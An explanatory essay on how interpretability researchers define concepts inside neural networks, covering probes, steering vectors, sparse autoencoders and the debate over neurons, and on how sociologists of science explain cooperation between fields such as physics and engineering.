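# How domain experts and machine learning researchers decide what counts as a concept in a neural network

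## What researchers mean by a concept inside a neural network

Before researchers can use a probe to look for "fear" in a language model or "passed pawn" in a chess network, they need an operational definition, i.e. a rule, formula, word list or set of labelled examples that stands in for the expert's concept. A chess player can define a passed pawn as one with no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the files next to it, but fear is harder to define. The definition comes from outside the network, and the probe's result depends on it.

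The work belongs to interpretability, the part of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that people design how a network learns but do not choose what it learns. As early as 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn concepts spread across many units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers working on language catalogued many kinds of information, such as parts of speech, sentence length and semantic roles, that they could extract from a network's internal numbers. Researchers still use the same basic method on much larger models.

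### The tools

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. A layer's list for a given input is called its activation. In a large language model, the activation for a single token (a word or piece of a word) can contain thousands of numbers, and none of them is labeled.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a concept's label from a network's activations. To probe for grammatical subjects, for example, a researcher collects sentences, has someone mark the subject in each, runs the sentences through the network, saves the activations at one layer and trains the probe on them. The probe's accuracy on sentences left out of training is the concept's decodability. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

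A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights therefore form a list as long as the activation, which defines a direction in activation space. Researchers call this direction a concept vector when they take it to represent the concept. They can also get a concept vector with less computation by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive examples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a concept may fill a subspace of several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different datasets can return different directions, each capturing part of the concept.

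To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation at one layer while the model processes a prompt, then checks whether the output changes. Adding a vector for refusal, for example, might make the model decline requests it would otherwise have fulfilled.

A sparse autoencoder does without labels, at least to begin with. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of a large learned set, and then rebuilds the activation from those features. Training minimises

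$$\|a - \psi(\phi(a))\|^2 + \lambda \|\phi(a)\|_1$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\phi$ produces the features, $\psi$ rebuilds the activation, and $\lambda$ sets the price of switching features on. Names come afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature and writes a description. Many different feature sets can do about equally well on this objective, as Joshi and colleagues stress, and the automated scores that researchers use to grade the descriptions can come out high even on random structure. So somebody still decides what the feature is a feature of. It just happens later.

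A concept vector depends on how an expert labels the examples. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and four example inputs have activations (3,0), (3,2), (1,0) and (1,2). An expert labels the first two as positive and the last two as negative. The positives average (3,1) and the negatives average (1,1), so the concept vector, which is the difference between these means, is (2,0). A new input with activation (2.5,4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The midpoint between the two averages, (2,1), scores 4, so the new input is classified as positive.

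Then a different expert sorts the same four inputs by another definition of the same word, and marks (3,0) and (1,0) as positive. The averages are now (2,0) and (2,2), and the concept vector is (0,−2). The midpoint scores −2, the new input scores −8, and the verdict flips to negative. Nothing in the network changed. Both probes also classify their own four examples perfectly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. The label set alone fixed the direction. (Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which leaves room for vastly more labellings that a probe can fit, some of them meaningless. Researchers use control tasks to check for that.)

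### Rival definitions of a concept

Most researchers who name parts of a network take a concept to be a description that a person can understand, such as "cat". In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat the description as a function $c(x)$ that returns the probability, in [0,1], that the concept is present in the input $x$. A neuron (one of the network's individual computing units) is also a function of the input, $f(x)$, as is a direction, a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature. To name a neuron, researchers compute the similarity between $f$ and each candidate $c$ on a set of test inputs, called the probing dataset, and pick the candidate with the highest score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng describe this as roughly the inverse of machine learning, which ordinarily searches for a network that matches a fixed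 human concept.

On this definition the evidence is a similarity score, and Yan and colleagues prove how far one can trust it. Take accuracy as the similarity, with $|C|$ candidate concepts and $n$ independently drawn test inputs. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy of the chosen concept falls short of the best candidate's by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

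With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 4.6 percentage points, which is fairly tight. But the guarantee applies only to the best candidate on the list, and only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the probing dataset. The name can still be wrong if the list lacks the expert's concept or if all the images come from one hospital, even when the bound holds.

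Whether a neuron counts as representing a concept also depends on the score. In one of their simulations, a concept is present in 1 input out of 1,000, and a neuron fires on 5 percent of inputs. The probabilities they set imply that the neuron fires on 90 percent of the inputs that contain the concept. They also imply high accuracy, since neuron and concept agree on 95 percent of all inputs, but very low precision, since only 1.8 percent of the inputs on which the neuron fires contain the concept. Defining a concept as a function leaves the choice of score to the researcher. It also leaves open where $c(x)$ comes from. Some studies use human annotators, while others use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, so that one network supplies the definitions for naming the parts of another.

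A looser definition counts any unit of information that the network reuses across many inputs as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. The researchers who looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess-playing system, needed a definition like this because existing chess books don't describe ideas that are new to chess. Barez and colleagues mention a suspicion that some meaningful computations inside networks may have no faithful description in natural language.

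Nobody can write labels here, so the evidence has to come from use. Either the unit functions the same way in new situations, or a person who learns it performs better. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt about one such attempt, in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts by solving board puzzles, without verbal explanation. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their commentary suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, though it was difficult to tell how completely. That difficulty seems inherent in the approach, because better play shows that a grandmaster learned something useful, but a further argument is needed to show that it is the same thing the network has.

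Joshi and colleagues instead focus on the tools, borrowing the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson. They say that what an interpreter can discover about a model depends on the available ways of interacting with it. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up doesn't tell them apart, but a magnet does. Similarly, a network may have structure that shows up only under the right intervention or the right variation in the data.

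On this view, the evidence is a statement of what the researcher did, together with the set of explanations that those interactions could not distinguish (an "equivalence class"). In the two-number network, if the only inputs available were (3,2), marked positive, and (1,0), marked negative, then a score based on the first number, the second number or their sum would classify both correctly. Those inputs could not show which score the expert had in mind. Joshi and colleagues give a realistic example with sentiment and topic. If every text in the data that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, no method can recover sentiment by itself from that data, and researchers need texts in which one changes without the other.

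These definitions can give different results for the same case. A direction that a model relies on constantly but that no phrase fits would count as a concept if concepts are reusable units of information, but not if they are human-readable descriptions. For Joshi and colleagues, the question has no answer until someone lists the available interventions. That is a bit unsatisfying for anyone who wants to know whether the model "has" a concept of fear, but it usefully makes researchers write down what would have counted against their claim.

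### Decoded, used, and the same as the expert's

"The model represents fear" can mean that a probe can decode fear from the activations, that the model uses that information to produce its output, or that the model has the same concept of fear as an emotion researcher. People often conflate these claims, but they need different evidence.

For decoding and use, Joshi and colleagues apply a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions onto a ladder of three rungs. Their running example is refusal:

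- *Association.* Activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a prompt. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might hold some other property that drives both the activations and the refusal.
- *Intervention.* Replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the tested conditions, and leaves open whether the effect would survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards).
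- *Counterfactual.* For one particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, a certain change to the activation would have produced a refusal.

Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Steering sits on the intervention rung. A successful steering experiment shows that pushing along a vector changes the model's behaviour, but it does not prove that the model uses the concept. The vector may combine several concepts, or it may make the network process the input in a way it normally does not. Before speaking of an internal variable, Joshi and colleagues would like to see the same vector work on other kinds of data, with effects confined to the intended concept, and ideally in a way that fits with the rest of the model's computation. In other cases, a linear probe reaches high accuracy, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

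To see how common the slippage is, they annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, and they acknowledge that some of the gap may therefore reflect the field's habits of wording more than overclaiming.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should pick proxy tasks on which success would bring a real goal nearer and judge methods by their results, which comes close to saying that a probe only has to work. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out the other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but then fail at the goal. They point to probes built on sparse-autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed. This answer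 looks strong for a safety auditor, who has to make judgements about inputs that nobody has tried yet. It matters much less to someone who only wants a decent sentiment classifier for data like last month's.

Pearl's ladder does not establish whether the model's concept matches the expert's. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chest-X-ray model that predicts pneumonia and attributes its decision to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", when the neuron actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. As long as the markings and opacity occur together in the test images, a probe on that neuron will decode lung opacity well. Switching the neuron off could change the pneumonia predictions, which would show that the model uses it, but a radiologist would be right to say that the neuron does not represent lung opacity. Finding the error requires images in which the markings or the opacity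 appear without the other, and someone who can identify those images. Measurement researchers would call this a question of construct validity, which is whether the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended concept.

### The dispute over neurons

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders pick out directions or learned features rather than individual neurons. Researchers had mostly given up on reading individual neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When GPT-4 wrote explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure and distinguishes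 polysemanticity from its usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some neurons must take part in several.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire who had worked on some of the early neuron studies, announced that he had changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its classic examples and that neurons are the interpretable units after all. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of concepts to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting related things as well during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive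 or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

Cammarata warns against relying on the 90 percent figure because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as "one thing", e.g. whether related idioms in two languages are one job or two. For the question of who defines a concept, this caveat is more interesting than the number, because someone has to decide where a neuron's concept ends even when its activations are all clearly related.

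Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review report, describes loud praise and some sharp criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

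The technical evidence for neurons as interpretable units is mixed so far, but more favourable than most researchers would have expected a few years ago. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, describable and predictable. Its sparsity test used one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks ("experts"). Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Fully explaining any single prediction is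 therefore a lot of work. These counts do not directly show whether each neuron has one job, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to examine that.

Others take a position in between. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects heavy compression in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that a language model's layers read from and add to) but not in the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a block of neurons, and finds that many of their learned features each track a single neuron. The remaining features vary between training runs but include further interpretable concepts that are missing from the neurons, so the findings don't fully support either side.

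Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The concept assigned to even one neuron therefore depends on whether researchers look at its inputs or its output. This neuron's inputs mix computer security with scripture, but it has a single clear effect on the output, and the automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

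For the safety tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons without labelled training examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. Scoring any of the detectors still required texts that someone had sorted into harmful and harmless.

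## How sociologists explain cooperation between fields that do not share a language

The person who labels texts as harmful or harmless, or marks the grammatical subject of a sentence, often works in a different field from the person who trains the probe, and the two may use the same word for different things. Historians and sociologists of science have studied this situation for decades, mostly among physicists, and have found that groups can get a lot done together without agreeing on what their shared words mean.

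The philosophical version of the problem comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn argued that the concepts of one scientific paradigm (roughly, a community's shared theories, methods and standards) have no exact translation into another, and he called such paradigms incommensurable. For example, physicists before and after Einstein both talk about mass, but Kuhn held that they mean different things by it, even at low speeds, the only case in which they can measure it the same way.

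### Trade without agreement on meaning

In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of physics Peter Galison answers Kuhn with Kuhn's own example. In the early twentieth century, four theorists disagreed about the mass of the electron. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, though they disagreed about the electron's shape. Henri Poincaré added another force to keep the electron from blowing apart. Einstein abandoned the attempt to explain the electron's mass this way and started from measurements made with clocks and rulers.

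Meanwhile, experimenters such as Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer were using electric and magnetic fields to measure the mass of fast electrons, at the speeds where Kuhn saw no common measure. All four theorists accepted that these measurements could decide between their theories. Lorentz conceded that Kaufmann's results contradicted his hypothesis and that he would have to abandon it. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly, but calculated predictions from his own theory so that the experimenters could test it.

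Galison explains how this was possible using anthropologists' accounts of trade. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants believed that if a godparent hid a peso note in his hand while the priest baptised a child, the note would receive the baptism instead. Its owner would then spend it while quietly calling its name, and expect it to come back with other money. The landowner who ran the shop saw the note as ordinary money, but the peasants and the landowner could still agree on the price of eggs.

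A trading zone is a setting where groups agree on the rules of an exchange even though what they exchange means something different to each group. In physics, theorists trade predictions for experimental results. A theorist may be certain that a particle exists because the theory fails without it, while the experimenter treats it as one more hypothesis to test on the next run of data. They can still agree on what would count as finding the particle.

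Galison adds that this kind of local coordination does not guarantee steady progress toward truth. A linguist can give an engineer a file of labelled sentences, and the engineer can report how well a probe decodes the labels. Both may be satisfied with the exchange, but that is not evidence that the probe has found what the linguist means by "subject".

### From jargon to creole

Groups that trade for long enough often develop a language for trading. The simplest is a jargon, which has a few terms for a specific job. A pidgin is a simplified language that speakers build from at least two existing ones, and it has no native speakers. If it grows rich enough for children to learn as their first language, linguists call it a creole. Galison applies these terms to scientific exchange, and he counts equations, diagrams and electronic circuits as parts of such languages.

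His main case is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began work on radar in late 1940. Its physicists could describe microwaves with Maxwell's equations, but the equations became unmanageable for complicated hardware. Its engineers had a quick algebra for circuits, which failed because microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the energy radiated away. The theorist Julian Schwinger and his coworkers eventually replaced each piece of microwave hardware with an imaginary circuit that had the same effect on the waves going in and out. A few numbers now summarized the details of the field inside, and the engineers could calculate again.

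The equivalent circuits belonged to neither group's earlier practice, so Galison does not regard them as a translation. In *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), he outlines the book and says that the vocabulary came from the physicists, who had more power, and the grammar from the engineers. By the end of the war, the pidgin had become a recognisable field, microwave physics. Students later trained in microwave electronics without belonging to either parent field, which makes it a creole in his terms.

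Sitting together helped the groups cooperate. One experimental physicist at the laboratory complained that seminars left out too much detail to be useful and that written reports were either too detailed or unread, so he wanted the groups to work in the same room.

A pidgin is useful partly because it leaves things out. In the early 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write one textbook on quantum field theory and ended up with two, one for experimentalists and one for theorists. The experimentalists' volume gives rules for calculating, for example, how a photon bounces off an electron. Its symbol ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle, while in the theorists' volume ψ is an operator that can create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. The experimentalists' volume also assumes that electrons obey the Pauli exclusion principle, which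 the theorists' volume proves. Readers of the two books can agree on how the photon bounces even though they disagree about what the equations describe.

According to Galison, the theorists simplified their theory for their colleagues by leaving out mathematical structure, exceptional cases, the links between its parts, and the explanation that held it together. An expert who writes labelling instructions for machine learning researchers probably leaves out similar things. This is an extrapolation from physics, but one can test it by checking whether a labelling guide omits exceptional cases and neighbouring concepts that an expert would have mentioned.

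Objects can also carry meaning between groups. For much of the twentieth century, particle physicists belonged to one of two detector traditions. Those in the image tradition took pictures of particle tracks with cloud chambers, photographic emulsions and bubble chambers, and a few good pictures could be enough to support a claim. Those in the logic tradition counted large numbers of events with Geiger counters, spark chambers and wire chambers, and argued from statistics. Logic physicists later adopted track-analysis programs that image physicists had written, such as PANG and KICK, and the traditions merged in the last quarter of the century.

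Galison compares such an object to a word in a pidgin, because it works in a new setting once people have stripped away its original context. Military censors relied on this after the war when they declassified almost all electronic instruments, confident that an instrument alone would not reveal its role in a weapon. Labelled datasets travel in much the same way. An engineer can download one and train a probe on it without knowing how the annotators handled hard cases, which the file usually doesn't record.

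### When groups merge and when they stay apart

Galison's examples mostly end in a new shared language. In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) think this is only one of several ways to cooperate. They start from their 2007 scheme, which sorts trading zones by how far the groups merge into a single culture and by how much coercion brings them together. They call an exchange a "trading zone" only if translation is a problem, and otherwise call it "trade".

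| | The groups merge | The groups stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Little coercion | Inter-language: a new shared language, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: the groups share only an object or a language |
| Much coercion | Subversive: one group's culture takes over the other's | Enforced: one group works to the other's orders, like galley slaves |

Biochemistry fits its cell well because it took what it needed from the languages of chemistry and biology without coercion. The radar laboratory fits less well. Its members created a new language, but they did so under the pressure of war and still thought of themselves as theorists, experimenters and engineers. The cells are therefore probably best read as the ends of two scales.

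Most probe building seems to belong on the right-hand side of the table. The linguist and the engineer keep their separate professions and share much less than a common field. According to Collins and colleagues, groups in a fractionated zone can share boundary objects and interactional expertise.

A boundary object is a thing that several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer developed the idea in a study of a museum, where amateurs, professionals and administrators had to cooperate. As Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Explanations as Boundary Objects*, summarise it, such an object has to be flexible enough to suit each group's needs and robust enough to remain recognisably the same thing. Star and Griesemer distinguished four types:

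- *Repositories*, such as a collection of samples that anyone can draw on.
- *Ideal types*, such as a diagram that leaves out local detail.
- *Coincident boundaries*, such as maps that have the same outline but different contents.
- *Standardised forms*, which let people report things in a uniform way.

A public dataset looks like a repository, and an annotation form is almost by definition a standardised form. But Collins and colleagues warn that people often use "boundary object" loosely, and that one should check whether the term explains anything. Calling a dataset a boundary object means only that two groups use it. To explain how they cooperate, one has to say what each group takes the labels to mean and why the difference hasn't stopped them from working together.

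### Talking a science without doing it

Groups can also share a language. Collins and Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. A 2008 review in American Scientist describes it as having enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully, for instance by performing experiments. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work. People acquire it by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners, not by reading alone.

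Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among the physicists searching for gravitational waves, coined the term to describe his own situation. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) reproduce part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the remaining improvement would come from the greater length of the full detectors, which were 4 kilometres long. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the full detectors would depend on. It hadn't, and Collins then asked whether noise might depend on the arrangement. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded that sort of noise as a hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

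Collins could not have built either detector, but he had found a question that a physicist had to answer. He still did not conclude that he deserved a vote on the decision. He wrote that the scientists had to take responsibility for it and that nothing depended on his own opinion.

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, an adaptation of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions another member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade of fieldwork. The organisers made this easier by banning mathematical questions, leaving out personal ones and editing the dialogues to hide differences of style. Other versions tested colour-blind people, people with perfect pitch and people who had been blind from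 an early age. Most of these experiments compare the pass rates of groups, so they provide little evidence of whether a particular person has the expertise.

Collins and Evans also defend a bolder claim, the "strong interactional hypothesis". It holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish them from a practitioner. Much of the criticism concerns this claim. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger held that understanding depends on having a body. The dispute centred on Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost completely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and Selinger stressed that she still had a body with a front and a back. Collins replied that her fluency was striking given how limited her body was.

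Rodrigo Ribeiro raised a more practical objection, with evidence that people who are more deeply involved in practical work understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear and take part in more of the talk, so the evidence doesn't separate the two influences. That is a fair reply, but the same problem affects evidence for the hypothesis. A test could refute the hypothesis only if the people who failed had had every chance to learn the language, and could support it only if the people who passed had learned from language alone. Collins and Evans admit that both conditions are rare. They expected their experiments with blind people to reveal the limit and were surprised when none appeared, but they now think the hypothesis needs changing to allow for the effects of some congenital conditions on early brain development.

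The critique *On interactional expertise* argues that Collins stretches the category until activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators all appear to have the same kind of knowledge. By 2015, Collins and Evans were themselves resisting proposals to broaden the term. To judge whether someone qualifies, they suggest asking how long the person has spent among the specialists and whether they know which publications the specialists take seriously. For example, in 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. The gravitational-wave community ignored it, but an outsider who found it in a library could not have known that, because it looked like any other scientific paper.

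A machine learning researcher who takes the definition of an emotion or a grammatical category from a published paper runs the same risk, because the paper may be one the field dropped years ago or one side's statement in a continuing dispute. Interactional expertise should be enough to avoid that mistake, whether or not the strong hypothesis holds, but not to produce labels that depend on trained perception. Even on Collins and Evans's account, conversation teaches people to understand a practice, not to carry it out, so a researcher who can discuss chest X-rays sensibly still can't read one.

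### Ambassadors, recruits and contractors

The 2007 scheme assumed that everyone on both sides would learn the other side's language. This is demanding, and in 2017 Collins and colleagues added four arrangements that require less language learning.

In the ambassadorial model, a group sends a few members to live among the other group and learn its language. When they return, they can tell their own group how the other would react to a proposal. Gravitational-wave physicists needed astronomers to point telescopes at the likely source of a signal, so they sent people to learn how astronomers think. In an email to the physicists in December 2016, one member agreed with colleagues that the astronomers would prefer more alerts to fewer. Collins and colleagues call this representing the other group, and they distinguish it from translation, which they think is always incomplete across a deep cultural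 divide.

Referred expertise works in the opposite direction. An astrophysicist joins the gravitational-wave group, brings knowledge from astrophysics, and learns enough of the group's language to be useful. Collins and colleagues expected both arrangements in this field to be temporary. Astronomers had complained that LIGO, whose name ends in "Observatory", was really a physics experiment. After it detected gravitational waves, it became an observatory, and the two communities began to merge.

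With deliverables, only the buyer has to understand the purpose of the work. A contractor who installs a seismometer near a detector needs to know how sensitive it must be, where it goes and how to connect it to a computer. He does not need to know that the physicists will use the readings to discard data spoiled by ground vibrations. In this respect his understanding is like that of a galley slave, who can pull on an oar without knowing that he is moving a ship, although Collins and colleagues note that a paid contract is less brutal.

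The Cardiff group learned the limits of this arrangement when it hired a software firm to write the program for its Imitation Game experiments. The group assumed that the firm would make adjustments as it came to understand the research, but the firm took its job to be whatever the group could formally specify in advance, and it charged extra for changes. The group eventually hired its own programmer, who became part of the research team. It advises bringing expertise into the team, rather than buying it, whenever the team can't completely specify that expertise at the outset.

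In multidisciplinary work, as Collins and colleagues use the term, several groups each deliver a piece, and none of them understands the whole. Someone has to fit the pieces together, and that person needs at least interactional expertise in every discipline involved. Collins and colleagues say the pieces hardly ever fit together by themselves, though funders tend to assume they will. They give no example of this arrangement succeeding.

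### What the models predict about probes

These sociologists wrote about physicists and programmers. Applying their models to probes is an interpretation, and the predictions below are not findings of theirs.

| Arrangement | In probe building | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-language | Experts and machine learning researchers work together for years and train students in both fields | The concept drifts away from its original meaning, and specialists outside the project dispute the labels |
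| Subversive | A benchmark becomes so dominant that the experts adopt its definition | Experts agree with the probe more and more, although the probe has not improved |
| Boundary object | Both sides use one dataset | They accept the same accuracy figure but disagree about what the network represents |
| Ambassador | A machine learning researcher spends months among the experts | The team catches outdated and disputed definitions early, but still needs experts for skilled labelling |
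| Referred expertise | An expert joins the team | The definition improves as odd cases turn up, but leans towards the recruit's own school of thought |
| Deliverables | Annotators label examples to a written specification | The labels are sound where the specification is complete and go wrong where it is silent |
| Multidisciplinary | Separate groups supply the definition, the labels and the probe | Every part passes its own checks, but the overall claim fails unless somebody understands all of them |

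The prediction about deliverables matters most because buying labels is so convenient. Buying them should work for a passed pawn, where a short rule settles every position. But a rule for fear might tell annotators to mark any passage that mentions being afraid or terrified. They would then leave out a character who jokes because she is frightened, and include one who is "afraid" that the shop has closed. The usual checks would miss these errors, because two annotators who follow the same incomplete rule will agree with each other, and a probe trained on their labels can reach high accuracy by learning the rule. The errors appear only when someone who knows the concept looks at cases that the rule's writer did not anticipate.

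However, annotators aren't as ignorant as the seismometer installer. Everyone has been afraid, so an annotator who ignores a bad rule may do better than one who obeys it. The labels would then reflect the everyday concept of fear, which may differ from an emotion researcher's. The prediction should therefore hold most strongly for concepts that are both technical and hard to put into words, such as a subtle sign on an X-ray. It would be wrong if bought labels for such concepts matched the experts' judgements on borderline cases about as well as bought labels do for concepts with a formal rule.

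### Who counts as an expert in machine learning

To judge whether a team made an expert part of its work or only obtained a deliverable from one, a reader needs to know who the expert was and what they did. Published papers often omit this. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviews 112 papers that describe the development of a machine learning system and refer in their titles to domain experts, human experts, expert knowledge or non-experts. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert, and for 29 papers Díaz and Smith could not infer a definition even from the rest of the text. In one paper, the "experts in biology" who evaluated a system were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

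When authors did explain the term, they usually pointed to education, certification or a job (42 papers). Some also looked for experience. The developers of one system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, wanted clinicians who had managed such patients, and asked them to decide from experience rather than from the official guidelines. That was sensible if one suspects that the guidelines omit part of what a good clinician knows.

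The experts' work fits the deliverables model fairly well, since they usually joined after someone else had decided what the system should do. In 45 papers, experts or non-experts provided source data, mostly by annotating examples. Experts took part in more than one phase of development in only 18 papers. They helped decide what the system should predict, or how people should use it, in 4 cases, and in a separate count, Díaz and Smith describe them as actual designers in 4.

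The review covers machine learning in general, and its percentages may not carry over to probes. It also searched only titles, so it missed papers in which experts did important work but the title didn't mention them. But the papers it found do mention expertise in their titles, and one would expect them to describe it better than most.

Even a clear job title can hide differences in what people know. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) propose replacing the line from novice to expert with a grid. One axis lists three kinds of knowledge, which are formal (theories from textbooks), instrumental (how to apply theories and use tools) and personal (lived experience and values). The other lists what the knowledge is about, which can be machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider social setting. They coded 58 papers on interpretability and found that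 the framework could describe the people in all of them. A doctor and a patient may both be "end users" of a medical model but occupy different parts of the grid. The distinction also matters for labels, since someone who has read a textbook definition of a symptom has formal knowledge of it but may still fail to recognise it in a patient.

A separate problem is that "expert" can mean expert in data science. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore data on *Titanic* passengers with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a model's prediction. The experts started with hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively, while the novices let its plots guide them. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The novices averaged 80.9 percent and the experts 74.2 percent, and the two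 groups were similarly confident. With so few people and standard deviations of about 17 points, the gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that skill with data made people better at reading the explanations.

In their first round of recruitment, Naqvi and colleagues received 400 responses with high scores on a validated test of AI literacy. In the interviews, they found that most of the participants knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. This is more or less what Collins and Evans would have expected, since conversation revealed a lack of expertise that the written test had missed. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through universities, professional groups and people they trusted.

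### Comparing mental models at work

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. It sorts the people involved with a model into three roles. Builders design and test the model, breakers use their knowledge of the domain, the product or the law to find its faults, and consumers use its output. One person can have several roles.

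Researchers often define interpretability as a match between a model's behaviour and one user's mental model, i.e. that user's idea of how the model works. The people Hong and colleagues interviewed described a more social process, in which builders repeatedly compared their own mental models with those of doctors, analysts and auditors over the life of a project. More than half mentioned such discussions. A doctor who worked on hospital models said his team met about every three weeks to give feedback. In finance, several builders asked business analysts at the start which variables should matter and why.

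Some teams turned what they heard into a formal rule. One interviewee's team noticed that its users expected simple things of the model, such as that a higher grade average or law school admission test score should never count against an applicant. The team wrote these expectations into the model as constraints and could then guarantee that it would obey them. This trade succeeded because the expectations were easy to specify completely. The users got something they could trust, and the engineers got a condition they could enforce, without anyone having to agree on what academic merit is.

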